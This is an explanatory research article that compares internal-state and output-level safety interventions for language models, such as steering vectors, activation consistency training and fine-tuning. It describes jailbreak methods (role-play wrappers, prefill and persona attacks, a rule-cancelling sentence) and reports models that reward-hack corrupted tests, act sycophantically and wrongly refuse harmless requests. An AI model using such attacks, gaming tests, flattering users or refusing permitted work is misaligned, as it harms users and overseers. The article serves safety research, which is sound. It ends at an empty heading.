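# How to test whether internal-state interventions generalise further than output-level ones

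## What is being compared, and why might one kind generalise further?

Developers can make a large language model safer in two broad ways. *Output-level interventions* act on the text it produces, by training it on better answers or by writing instructions into its prompt. *Internal-state interventions* act on the numbers that the network computes between reading a request and answering it. Some researchers expect internal-state interventions to generalise better to situations that the training data did not cover. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024), for instance, presents work on a model's internals as "more generalizable" than work on its input or output text. This expectation is hard to test because the two kinds of intervention differ in several ways at once.

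### Between the prompt and the answer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for each possible next token. The *weights* are the numbers the model learned in training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. The *activations* are the intermediate results the model computes for a particular prompt.

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the layers communicate through one running vector per token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define this *residual stream* as the sum of the token's own starting vector $e$ and the outputs $o_k$ of all the layers so far:

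$$h_\ell = e + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} o_k$$

Each layer applies a linear projection to the residual stream, computes something from the result, and adds its output to the stream. The stream is a vector that has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Since the layers work by addition, an experimenter can also add a direction, called a *steering vector* $v$, to the activations while the model runs. This changes $h$ to $h + mv$, where the number $m$ sets the strength. A common way to find $v$ is to subtract one average activation from another. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, took 100 pairs of instructions, each with one harmful instruction (write a script that exploits software vulnerabilities) and one harmless one (give three tips for staying healthy). They averaged each group's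 activations at the last token, in layer 14 of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B, and subtracted one average from the other to get a "refusal direction". Adding this direction makes a model refuse more. Deleting it makes the model more likely to comply, and the standard chat model then refused only about 20% of 520 harmful requests.

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property of a prompt or answer from the model's activations. A probe doesn't change the model by itself, but it becomes part of an intervention when its score is used in training. For example, a 2024 method by Papadatos and Freedman lowers the reward for answers in which a probe detects sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

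*Fine-tuning* means training the weights further on new data. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a target response $y$, and training lowers the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that response. Preference training uses two responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so many experiments use LoRA (*LoRA*, 2021), which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains an addition $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, thin matrices of width 8 reduce the number of trained values from almost 17 million to 65,536.

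Finally, a test involves *distribution shift* if its examples come from a distribution $P'$ that differs in a stated way from the training distribution $P$. Test examples drawn from $P$ are *in-distribution*. Shifted tests matter because features that predicted well in training may become irrelevant or misleading on the new data (*Predicting is not Understanding*, 2022). One intervention generalises further than another if more of its effect remains under the shift.

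### Three choices behind two labels

Anyone who builds an intervention must choose where to compute the training signal, what to change, and what information to supply. These choices are largely independent.

| Method | Site of the training signal | What changes | Information supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Probabilities of the target tokens | Weights | Target responses |
| Preference training | Relative probabilities of two responses | Weights | Pairs of responses, one marked as better |
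| Prompting | None; a person reads outputs and rewrites the prompt | Input text, and through it the activations | An instruction, sometimes with examples |
| Steering by difference of means | Activations | Activations at run time | Two labelled sets of prompts |
| Steering vector trained on text | Probabilities of the target tokens | Activations at run time | Target responses |
| Activation-matching loss | Activations | Weights | Prompts or texts whose activations should move or stay put |

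The last two rows show why the labels mislead. Zou and colleagues' own method, representation rerouting, belongs in the bottom row. It fine-tunes the model with LoRA on a set of harmful texts and a set of ordinary texts. On the harmful texts, the loss is the cosine similarity between the new model's activations and the original model's, cut off at zero, so training pushes the new activations until they are perpendicular to the old ones. On the ordinary texts, the loss is the distance between the new and old activations, so training keeps them close together. After training, the model runs like any other fine-tuned model.

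The opposite mixture is just as common. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* that ReFT and several related methods edit activations but find the edit by minimising a standard fine-tuning loss. Such a method intervenes on internal states, but its training signal is as output-level as that of supervised fine-tuning. If it generalises well, an activation-level training signal cannot be the reason.

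How much does it matter whether one edits weights or activations? Less than the vocabulary suggests. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write every such change as an addition to the activations:

$$\Delta h = m_1\,\Delta W\,h + m_2\,\Delta b$$

A weight change $\Delta W$ adds a term that depends on the current activation $h$, whereas a steering vector changes the layer's constant term by $\Delta b$. When steering vectors, LoRA and direct weight changes were trained with the same two objectives, one supervised and one preference-based, they produced curves of very similar shape as their strength increased. Using calculus, Adila and colleagues showed that small weight changes and small activation changes inside a layer's feed-forward block have the same first-order effect except for one term. When they trained an edit at the end of each layer, its accuracy came within 0.2%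 to 0.9% of full fine-tuning with 0.04% as many trained parameters.

The algebra leaves two differences between weight changes and activation edits. First, Adila and colleagues show that they can express somewhat different functions, and that the two together can express more than either alone. Second, a plain steering vector adds the same vector to the activations on every prompt, so it is applied to any held-out prompt, including those where it is unwanted, whereas a LoRA update may have a large effect on the training prompts and almost none elsewhere.

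Prompting fits the scheme least well. It has no training signal. Most comparisons treat it as an output-level baseline because people judge a prompt by the text it produces, but *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) argues that a prompt is a kind of activation steering whose strength varies by token.

### The case for working on internal states

The best argument for internal-state methods starts from underspecification, an old problem in machine learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training procedure as *underspecified* when it could return many predictors that do equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. Nothing in the procedure distinguishes them, so it returns an arbitrary one. The paper reports that models for vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records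 performed differently on purpose-built stress tests despite equal in-distribution scores, sometimes when only the random seed differed.

Refusal training gives a simple example of how this could go wrong. Suppose every harmful request in the training set contains a violent phrase and no harmless request does. One model learns to refuse when the user intends harm, while another learns to refuse when such a phrase appears. The first two requests below are typical of the training set, and the other two are held out. The balloon example comes from *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026).

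| Request | Intent to harm | Violent phrase | Intent rule | Phrase rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I blow up a house? | yes | yes | refuse | refuse |
| How do I bake bread? | no | no | answer | answer |
| What would reduce my neighbour's house to rubble? | yes | no | refuse | **answer** |
| How do I blow up a balloon? | no | yes | answer | **refuse** |

The two models give identical answers on the training set. If they also assign the same probabilities, their loss is identical, so further training on that set will not favour the better rule. Their answers differ only on the paraphrase and the balloon, both of which the phrase rule gets wrong.

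Real models do lean towards the phrase rule. *XSTest* (2023), which introduced a suite of safe prompts containing alarming words, blamed wrongful refusals on "lexical overfitting" to those words. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, measured the effect more directly. They took harmful training requests, removed the harm and kept the remaining wording, so that stealing documents from a filing cabinet became retrieving them legally. A Llama 3 variant without safety training refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After supervised fine-tuning on a mix of refusals and ordinary instructions, it refused 71.4%. When the researchers reworded the same requests, the rate fell step by step, to 45.4% for the loosest paraphrase. The drop of 26 points tracks distance from the training wording, since every version was harmless. (Refusals also rose on quite unrelated questions,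 so wording is not the whole story.)

If the model already represents harmful intent somewhere in its activations, an internal-state method could apply a signal there to select the intent rule, which the outputs cannot do. Zou and colleagues also argue that output training teaches the model to enter a refusing state but leaves the states that lead to harmful text reachable for anyone who gets past the refusal. Disrupting those states, they argue, would block the harmful text whichever prompt was used. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-Tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) offers some support from a synthetic set-up. Three output-trained methods made safe and unsafe inputs form separate clusters in the model's activations, but jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal) fell nearer the safe cluster, and the model treated them more like safe inputs.

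### The ambiguity follows the method inside

There is a gap in this argument, and a small calculation exposes it. Suppose a layer represents intent along a direction $\mathbf{u}$ with strength $a$, and wording along a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{s}$ with strength $b$:

$$h = a\,i\,\mathbf{u} + b\,w\,\mathbf{s}$$

Here $i$ is 1 for a harmful request and $w$ is 1 if the phrase appears; each is 0 otherwise. Harmful training prompts then have activation $a\mathbf{u} + b\mathbf{s}$, and harmless ones have activation zero. The difference of means is $d = a\mathbf{u} + b\mathbf{s}$, a blend of the two features.

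Each prompt's score is its product with $d$. Harmful training prompts score $a^2 + b^2$ and harmless ones score 0, so a sensible cut-off is halfway between. The house-to-rubble paraphrase scores $a^2$ and the balloon scores $b^2$. If $a > b$, both land on the correct side. If $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the cut-off is 2.5, the paraphrase scores 1 and the balloon scores 4, so both land on the wrong side and the internal method has learned the phrase rule.

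An output-level method could use the same activations to train a linear readout, by gradient descent from zero, to predict "refuse" or "answer". Each step moves the readout's direction along the training activations, and the only non-zero one is $d$, so the readout ends up pointing the same way as the steering vector. In this toy model, it makes no difference whether the signal is applied to activations or outputs. Whether either method finds the intent rule depends on whether the network already represents intent more strongly than wording. Fine-tuning a whole network can also rebuild the features, and a real difference between the methods could arise there. But working on activations does not by itself explain why a method would find the intent rule. The vulnerability script and the health tips in Abbas and colleagues' example pair differ in subject and vocabulary as well as in harm.

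One could fix the toy by adding the balloon to the training data, which would help the steering vector and the fine-tuned model equally.

### The case for working on outputs

A model's activations matter to users only through its behaviour. An output loss measures that behaviour directly, at least on the training prompts, while an activation loss measures a stand-in. Output training also changes the model's internals, because its gradients pass through every trainable layer, and it produced the clusters that Jain and colleagues found.

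A model can also meet an activation target and still behave badly. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) ran Gemma 2 2B on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and overwrote its activations with those from the same question without the suggestion. Overwriting every layer at every prompt position simulates a perfect score on an activation-matching loss over the prompt. The model then avoided the sycophantic answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without overwriting and 65% when only a single middle layer was overwritten. The remaining 14% may be ordinary factual mistakes, or the model may have picked up the suggestion again once the overwriting stopped and the answer began. Matching activations therefore removed most of the sycophantic answers, but only when the target covered all layers, and a trained model will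 not match it perfectly. The researchers had expected that if activations could be trained to match at all, this would clearly beat training on outputs, but they report that they were wrong.

Output-level methods can also avoid the phrase rule, given better data. Kim and Kim fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 256 safety examples plus general instructions and varied only the wording of the refusals. When each refusal opened with a stock apology followed by a reason, the model answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts. It answered 71% when the apology was removed and the reason kept, and 80% when the reasons named the specific act. Compliance with openly harmful requests stayed between 2% and 6%. Xue and colleagues instead changed the harmless half of the data, replacing about 22,000 general instructions with 248 examples built from the harmless wording of the harmful requests. Refusals of grade-school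 maths problems fell from 96% to 1%. The defence also weakened somewhat, with the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled rising from 1.4% to 8% on one set. Both experiments sharply reduced wrongful refusals by changing the information in the data, while keeping the training signal on the tokens.

### A version of the claim that can fail

The claim becomes testable once it fixes everything except the difference in question. Take an internal-state method $I$ and an output-level method $O$. Build both on the same model, from the same information, at the same cost. Write $B_{\text{in}}$ for how often the model behaves as wanted on in-distribution tests, and $B_{\text{out}}$ for the same rate on a *held-out shift*, a test set that differs from the training data in a stated way and that nobody used to build, tune or select either method. The claim is then:

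$$\text{if } B_{\text{in}}(I) \approx B_{\text{in}}(O), \text{ then } B_{\text{out}}(I) > B_{\text{out}}(O)$$

Each condition removes a *confound*, another difference between the two methods that could explain the result. Information has to match because, in the toy calculation, whichever method gets the balloon example does better. The methods also have to match in *tuning budget* (the number of configurations tried, and the compute and human effort behind them) and in *capability damage* (the loss of unrelated skill or of willingness to answer harmless requests). Capability damage has to match because a model that refuses everything would generalise its refusals perfectly.

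Matching the in-distribution effect is the easiest condition to overlook. Each setting of a method, such as a steering strength or a learning rate, is an *operating point* with its own effect and side effects, and a stronger setting may look better under a shift merely because it is stronger everywhere. In Zou and colleagues' tests on Mistral 7B, nearly all of them attacks, the original model fulfilled an average of 76.7% of harmful requests, a version trained against attacks 31.7%, and the rerouted model 9.8%. Without any attack, the figures were already 57.8%, 16.5% and 4.9%. The rerouted model was far ahead before any shift, so the averages don't show how much of its lead comes from better generalisation. They may also overstate its robustness, since Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, broke the defence completely with a modified version of one of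 the attacks.

D'Amour and colleagues found that models with equal in-distribution scores can generalise differently when only their random seeds differ. Comparing $I$ and $O$ therefore takes several runs of each method, and a gap between them counts only if it exceeds the gap between runs of the same method.

If an internal-state intervention generalises further, any of the three choices could be the cause. To find out which, an experimenter can hold the information fixed and test all four combinations of signal (token-level or activation-level) and target (weights or run-time activations). If the activation-level signal generalises further with both targets, that supports the usual explanation for the claim. If run-time edits generalise further than weight changes with both signals, the advantage comes from the form of the edit. If all four combinations generalise equally well, earlier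 advantages probably came more from data, intervention strength or tuning than from working inside the model.

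## What have direct comparisons found, and what do they leave unsettled?

Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind first overwrote a model's activations to see whether training a model to match them was worthwhile. They then trained five models with a loss on their activations and, separately, with a loss on their text, using the same prompt pairs for both. Both methods change the weights, so the comparison covers half of the four-way design above, varying the signal while keeping the target fixed. The two methods did equally well on sycophancy, but the output-level method stopped far more jailbreaks. Later comparisons disagree on which method works better, and most share the weakness that their methods differ in more than the site of the signal.

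### One set of prompt pairs, two losses

Both methods start from pairs of prompts. The *clean* prompt $x_c$ is a plain question or request. The *wrapped* prompt $x_w$ contains the same text plus something that should make no difference, such as the user's remark that they like answer A, or a role-play story around a harmful request. Training pushes the model to react to the wrapped prompt as it already reacts to the clean one, so nobody has to write example answers.

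*Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes its target from the model's text. The model, with its original weights $\theta_0$, answers the clean prompt. Supervised fine-tuning then raises the probability of that same answer $y$ after the wrapped prompt. In the notation of *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), the loss for one pair is

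$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_w), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_c)$$

*Activation consistency training* (ACT), the DeepMind team's own method, takes its target from the residual stream. The loss is the squared distance between the activations on the two prompts, averaged over all $L$ layers and a set $S$ of token positions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \frac{1}{|S|\,L} \sum_{t \in S} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\lVert h_{\theta,t,\ell}(x_w) - h_{\theta_0,t,\ell}(x_c) \right\rVert^2$$

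The clean activations stay fixed, so training changes only the wrapped ones. ACT's loss covers only the prompt, not the response. Training diverged when the researchers matched activations at every position, so they restricted $S$ to the longest suffix the two prompts share. That suffix includes the whole question if the user's remark comes before the question, but it can be as short as a single end-of-text token if a jailbreak adds text after the request.

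For sycophancy, the researchers took multiple-choice questions from three existing sets and added a user's stated preference for a wrong answer to each. They tested on MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark. They included wrong suggestions to measure sycophancy and left them out to measure knowledge.

For jailbreaks, they took harmful instructions from the HarmBench benchmark and wrapped them in role-play, in adversarial prefixes and suffixes, or in long lists of harmless requests. They kept only the pairs where the model refused the clean prompt and complied with the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model. The tests used harmful requests from two other sets, ClearHarm and WildGuardTest. Harmless requests that look harmful came from XSTest and part of WildJailbreak.

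The models were Gemma 2 (2B and 27B), Gemma 3 (4B and 27B) and Gemini 2.5 Flash with its thinking mode off. All runs trained only the attention blocks. The researchers swept the learning rate for each method and kept the run with the highest harmonic mean

$$F = \frac{2sb}{s+b}$$

where $s$ is the share of prompts on which the model resisted (the wrong suggestion or the harmful request) and $b$ is MMLU accuracy or the share of harmless requests answered. For jailbreaks, they computed $F$ on HarmBench and a separate over-refusal set, so the final test sets played no part in the choice.

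### Level on sycophancy, far apart on jailbreaks

Each cell below gives the untrained model, then ACT, then BCT, in per cent. The last two columns average two test sets each.

| Model | Resists wrong suggestion | Attack success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49 / 64 / 62 | 47 / 19 / 9 | 83 / 82 / 80 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70 / 82 / 80 | 58 / 19 / 10 | 84 / 85 / 81 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62 / 73 / 74 | 70 / 58 / 27 | 94 / 95 / 89 |
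| Gemma 3 27B | 68 / 80 / 80 | 66 / 48 / 15 | 95 / 97 / 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86 / 87 / 89 | 58 / 38 / 6 | 94 / 88 / 76 |

Averaged over the five models, ACT resisted 77.3% of wrong suggestions and BCT 76.9%. This near-tie is less convincing on Flash, where ACT gained less than a point over the untrained model and lost 2.5 points of MMLU accuracy. The researchers also tried two other output-level methods: DPO, a form of preference training, and supervised fine-tuning on answers from an older model. The choice of output-level method mattered more than the choice between ACT and BCT. On every model, the gap between the best and worst of the three was at least four times the gap between ACT and BCT. DPO beat both ACT and BCT on Gemma 2 2B, resisting 72% of wrong suggestions, but it made sycophancy worse on Flash, where resistance fell from 86% to 73%.

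On all five models, jailbreaks succeeded less often after BCT than after ACT, but models answered more harmless requests after ACT. The trade-off was sharpest on Flash, where attacks succeeded 38.1% of the time after ACT and 5.7% after BCT, while the model answered 88.3% of harmless requests after ACT and 75.5% after BCT. Models trained with BCT mostly refused flatly, while those trained with ACT more often explained their refusals or played along with the role-play without giving the dangerous information.

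BCT and ACT change the model differently. During sycophancy training on Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the clean and wrapped activations move further apart, and ACT barely reduced BCT's loss on the target text. But BCT could still act on the relevant internal state. ACT's distance counts every coordinate of the residual stream equally, so it can increase even if BCT aligns the few that determine the answer.

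When Flash was trained on the ACT and BCT losses together, 6.6% of attacks succeeded and it answered 75.7% of harmless requests, almost the same as with BCT alone. The researchers reused the best settings from the separate runs, which weighted ACT's loss at $10^{-4}$ and BCT's at 1, and they suspect that BCT's gradient dominated ACT's. The combined run therefore gives little evidence about whether the two methods could complement each other.

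These results overturned the team's expectation about training on internals. In the post accompanying the paper, Irpan, Turner and colleagues recommend BCT overall because it simplifies training pipelines.

### Why the jailbreak gap is hard to read

A fair test of generalisation compares methods that work equally well in-distribution, and ACT and BCT did not. Irpan and colleagues plotted all their Flash runs on the validation sets, whose harmful requests come from HarmBench, as the training requests do. Even on these sets, the ACT runs lowered attack success much less than the BCT runs. ACT's worse results on ClearHarm and WildGuardTest therefore don't show that its effect generalises worse, because the effect may just have been weaker to begin with.

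The selection rule widened BCT's lead over ACT on Flash. The rule uses a harmonic mean, which sits close to the smaller of its two inputs, and for untrained Flash the smaller one is safety. It therefore favours runs that give up helpfulness for safety, as some BCT runs did. Suppose a milder BCT run had answered 88.3% of harmless requests, as ACT did. If the test scores stand in for the validation scores, that run would have been selected only if its attack success rate was below about 20%. At 25%, it would have lost to the published BCT run but still beaten ACT's 38.1%. The researchers confirm that some BCT settings gave smaller safety gains with less loss of helpfulness. Comparing the methods at equal helpfulness would thus shrink BCT's lead on Flash by an unknown amount. It probably wouldn't remove the lead everywhere, since on Gemma 2 2B the two methods answered nearly the same share of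 harmless requests and BCT still had half ACT's attack success rate.

ACT's loss covers only the ending that the prompts share, which puts it at a disadvantage when a jailbreak adds text after the request. The loss may then cover a single token, while BCT trains on a full refusal. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens ACT against such jailbreaks, although ACT still made them succeed less often. In their example of a sycophantic prompt, the user's remark comes first, so the loss covers the whole question, which may be why ACT did about as well as BCT on sycophancy. Scoring jailbreaks that add text before the request separately from those that add it after would show how much of the gap between ACT and BCT on jailbreaks comes from this restriction.

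The training data put BCT at a disadvantage on helpfulness. Because of the filter, every BCT target in the jailbreak runs is a refusal, and the researchers added no harmless requests to balance them. Such training data would ordinarily include some, and Xue and colleagues' 248 harmless examples show that even a small number can have a large effect. With them, BCT-trained models would probably have answered more harmless requests, though they might also have been less safe.

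Other features of the design could favour either method. The most important is that the tests mix jailbreak types from the training data with unseen ones and report a single score, so they can't show how much of each method's effect carries over from seen to unseen jailbreaks. On ClearHarm, BCT probably does still stop more of the unseen attacks than ACT. If half of the jailbreaks were unseen, BCT's 2.9% attack success rate on Flash would mean a rate of at most 5.8% on the unseen half. For ACT to do better than that, given its overall rate of 52.2%, attacks of the types it trained on would have to succeed nearly 99% of the time.

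Sampling error could also have made the gap look larger or smaller than it is. The harmless sets contain 86 prompts (XSTest) and 105 (WildJailbreak). On Flash, ACT and BCT differ by three prompts on XSTest. Nearly all of ACT's advantage comes from WildJailbreak, where the model trained with ACT answered 95.2% of prompts and the one trained with BCT answered 73.1%. If the prompts are treated as independent, the average gap of 12.8 points has a rough 95% interval of 5 to 20 points, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain.

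The attack tests have many more prompts, 1,068 for ClearHarm, but many are versions of the same request. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, count 179 requests in ClearHarm, so each appears about six times. Intervals that treat all 1,068 prompts as independent are too narrow, and they also leave out variation between training runs. The 49-point gap on ClearHarm would remain after correcting for both, but the sycophancy differences of one or two points might not.

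Finally, a prompted copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers. On deliberately difficult cases, it agreed with the researchers 91% of the time about unsafe answers and 79% of the time about refusals of harmless requests. It checked only whether the model refused, not how good the answer was. If ACT also made the model evasive on harmless requests, the judge may have counted some of those evasions as answers, which would overstate ACT's performance.

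### A small experiment with the opposite result

In 2025, Carauleanu and colleagues used a method called *self-other overlap* to reduce deception. It trains a model to have similar activations for text about itself and text about someone else. In 2026, a forum user who didn't know of ACT applied the same kind of loss to jailbreaks and arrived at a method very close to ACT.

The experiment used Qwen 2.5 1.5B and one jailbreak, a claim that the user is a novelist who needs the information for a character. It used 150 HarmBench requests for training and another 50 for testing. The loss, applied only at layer 18, pulled the activations for the request wrapped in this claim towards those for the direct request. When trained on this loss alone, the model broke and began to treat every request as a search for numbers divisible by three. The experimenter therefore added a penalty for changing the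 model's token probabilities on the direct request, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and tried four weights for it. The output-level comparison, effectively BCT, was supervised fine-tuning on the wrapped requests, with the model's own refusals of the direct requests as targets.

With a penalty weight of 1/8, activation matching raised refusals of the wrapped test requests from around 20% to a little under 90%. All three versions of fine-tuning that the experimenter tried raised them less. Even the fine-tuned version that harmed helpfulness least raised refusals on XSTest's 250 safe prompts from 58% to 72%, while activation matching produced no such rise. Both methods also increased refusals under a second jailbreak, not used in training, in which the user is a screenwriter adapting a novel. The experimenter suspects that fine-tuning did so only by making the model refuse more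 of everything.

Taken at face value, this favours the internal method on safety and helpfulness together. But the methods differed in more than the site of the signal, and several of the differences favoured activation matching:

- The KL penalty is itself a loss on token probabilities. It held the model close to its original behaviour, and fine-tuning had no equivalent.
- The experimenter compared penalty weights and three layers using the same 50 requests that supplied the reported results. Choosing the best of several settings on the test set inflates its score. Fine-tuning got a choice of which weights to train, but no comparable search over its strength.
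- Neither method trained on harmless examples, whose absence tends to hurt fine-tuning on refusals more.

With 50 requests, a rate near 90% also has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The experimenter counted refusals by keyword, which probably catches stock refusals better than unusual ones. That could exaggerate both fine-tuning's success on harmful requests and its damage on safe ones, so the net effect could go in either direction. The second jailbreak only replaces the novelist with a screenwriter, so its results are weak evidence about other kinds of jailbreak.

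The KL penalty may explain why activation matching did so much better here than in the DeepMind study. Irpan and colleagues gave ACT a tiny weight because even small activation gradients could change behaviour a lot, and a penalty that preserves ordinary behaviour might allow a larger weight. But a KL penalty made a related method less effective. Gautam and colleagues trained a model to match its attention weights, which set how much each position draws on earlier ones. Mixing in even a small share of a KL penalty on general text raised the rate of biased answers on held-out sycophancy questions from 2.3% to 10.2%. The two results don't contradict each other, because that penalty applied to unrelated text, while the forum user's applied to the direct requests. Someone would have to run ACT and BCT with and without the same penalty to settle the question.

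### A follow-up in which the winner depends on the task

Gautam and colleagues compared BCT and ACT with two new internal methods: AttCT, the attention-matching method just mentioned, and MLPCT, which matches activations inside the feed-forward blocks. On sycophancy, the internal methods did better than in the DeepMind study. Averaged over five models, AttCT cut biased answers on held-out questions to 1.9% of their original rate, and MLPCT cut them to 19%. Both clearly beat BCT.

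Their test of *persona attacks* comes closest to comparing how well the methods generalise. These attacks list biographical facts about a person, each harmless on its own, until the model starts to answer as that person. The researchers trained each method on 200 prompts with facts about Hitler and tested it on 44 personas. The table gives results for prompts with 32 facts.

| Method | Adopts the training persona | Adopts harmful personas (mean of 24) | Alignment score with harmless personas (mean of 20) |
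|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50% | 93% | 90 |
| BCT | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| ACT | 0% | 39% | 96 |
| MLPCT | 0% | 0% | 60 |
| AttCT | 67% | 49% | 98 |

ACT and BCT look equal on the training persona and far apart on the others, as one would expect if BCT, the output-level method, generalised further. There are two reasons for caution. First, each persona's rate rests on six answers, and with none out of six the true rate could still be as high as 39%. That is ACT's average over the harmful personas, so its true rate on the training persona may be just as high. Second, although the other personas were new, all four test questions, such as "What is your name?", were also used in training. This favours BCT, because only its loss covered the answers. MLPCT suppressed the new personas as completely as BCT did, so the results don't divide neatly between internal and output-level methods. However,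 MLPCT scored exactly 60 for every harmless persona, which looks more like a stock reply than preserved assistant behaviour.

In other tests, the internal methods had no usable training signal. A *prefill attack* starts the model's reply with the first words of a compliant answer. In these models, the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that position, so the prompt's activations are identical with and without the prefill. A loss that compares them is zero from the start. BCT's loss covers the positions after the prefill begins, and it removed the attack's effect completely on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. ACT left Llama almost unchanged: the prefill raised compliance by 50 points, compared with 52 before training. On Gemma, the rise went from 36 points to 80. A loss of zero cannot explain that change, so something else in that run must have changed the model. The comparison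 reflects where each loss applied, so it doesn't show how activation-level training generalises when the activations it compares differ.

Long conversations gave a similar result. After 20 turns in which the user rejected every answer, Gemma 3 27B wrote highly distressed replies in 62% of conversations before training with either method. BCT reduced this to zero, and ACT raised it to 90%. The clean prompt contained only the original question, so most of the conversation had no clean counterpart for ACT to match.

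One transfer result from these runs bears directly on the question, but it supports neither side until someone resolves a contradiction in how the paper describes the score. After training on frustration, the score on ClearHarm rose from 0.49 to 0.87 for BCT and fell to between 0.34 and 0.39 for the internal methods. The paper's appendix defines the score as the share of harmful requests refused, which would mean that BCT made the model safer in an area it was not trained on. The main text presents the same 0.49 and 0.87 as attack success, which would mean that BCT made the model less safe there. The runs did include a useful control that Irpan and colleagues and the forum user lacked, a model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions with no consistency loss. Its score rose to 0.65, so about 40% of BCT's change came from fine-tuning of any kind.

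Both methods also train a model to copy its own behaviour on clean prompts, whether in text or in activations, so they make things worse if that behaviour is bad. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to misbehave in controlled ways and applied seven kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT, to 108 of them. Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) usually became rarer, but sycophancy usually became worse, and each of the seven methods reduced it in fewer than half of runs. Irpan and colleagues had avoided copying bad behaviour by keeping only prompts on which the model already behaved well.

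### Steering against written rules

The comparisons above all involved training weights. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) instead edited activations at run time in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. Their output-level baseline was a prompt with written rules against reward hacking. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with corrupted tests, which it could pass only by cheating. It cheated in 27% of 60 attempts without any intervention, in 2% with the written rules, and in none with the best steering vectors. The difference between 2% and none is a single attempt, so the prompt and the steering were in practice equally effective on these tasks.

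That would be a good starting point for a test of generalisation, but the researchers ran each further test on only one of the two methods. They tried the steering vectors, but not the written rules, on 309 natural-language tasks with other opportunities to cheat. They also added a sentence to the programming tasks telling the model to disregard any rule that stopped it passing the tests. This undid most of the benefit of the written rules, but they didn't try it on the steered models. Steering might have held up better, because a vector contains no rule for a user to cancel, or it might also have failed, because the sentence changes the activations that the vector is added to.

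The study is more informative about two kinds of steering vector, both added at the same layer. The researchers computed one as the difference in activations between sentences in which the model decided to cheat and sentences in which it declined. They trained the other to raise the token probabilities of honest sentences and lower those of cheating ones. This comparison supplies the missing half of the four-way design because it varies the signal while always making the edit at run time. On the programming tasks, each vector eliminated cheating at some strengths. On the natural-language tasks, the untreated model cheated 42% of the time, and the rate fell to 28% with the activation-based vector and 23% with the token-trained one. The token-trained vector also produced more broken answers, 11% against 1%. The share of answers that were both honest and complete was 72% with the activation-based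 vector and 67% with the token-trained one, with overlapping intervals.

Even this test was not fully held out, because the researchers chose the steering strengths on 91 other tasks from the new domain. They also trained a second token-based vector with target sentences that suited that domain and did not mention submitting code. With this vector, 82% of answers were honest and complete. Rewriting six short sentences and steering somewhat more strongly made about three times as much difference as the choice between activations and tokens.

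## Which distribution shifts should be held out?

Meek and colleagues' natural-language tasks differed from their programming tasks in subject, answer format and the kind of cheating they allowed. Steering worked less well on the natural-language tasks, but nobody can tell which of these differences mattered. A failure is easier to interpret when the test set changes one thing at a time. The table lists eight such changes and, for each, a likely explanation if a method that worked before the change fails after it.

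| What changes | If an internal-state method fails | If an output-level method fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The direction or loss captured particular words in the training prompts | The model tied its trained response to those words |
| Topic | The direction mixes the behaviour with the training subjects | The model learned the behaviour for those subjects only |
| Language | The direction is partly specific to one language, or its strength is wrong for others | The model tied the behaviour to text in the training language |
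| Difficulty | The model doesn't represent the property (truth, say) reliably on hard questions | The model learned what good answers to easy questions look like |
| Answer format | The direction encodes option letters, or acts at the wrong token positions | Training changed the choice of option and little else |
| Conversation length | The effect fades over many turns, or a constant push garbles long answers | Early instructions lose influence, or training covered only short prompts |
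| System prompt | A strength tuned under a neutral prompt is wrong under another | The model treats the behaviour as a default that instructions can override |
| Later fine-tuning | New training works around the features that the edit acts on | New training overwrites the behaviour |

These readings are hypotheses. If both methods fail on the same shift, the cause may be something they share, such as the model or the training data. The unmodified model should also be tested on every shift, because a new language or a harder question can change its behaviour even without an intervention. GENIES, a 2023 benchmark discussed in the next section, applies a range of shifts to reward models.

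### Large shifts and separating shifts

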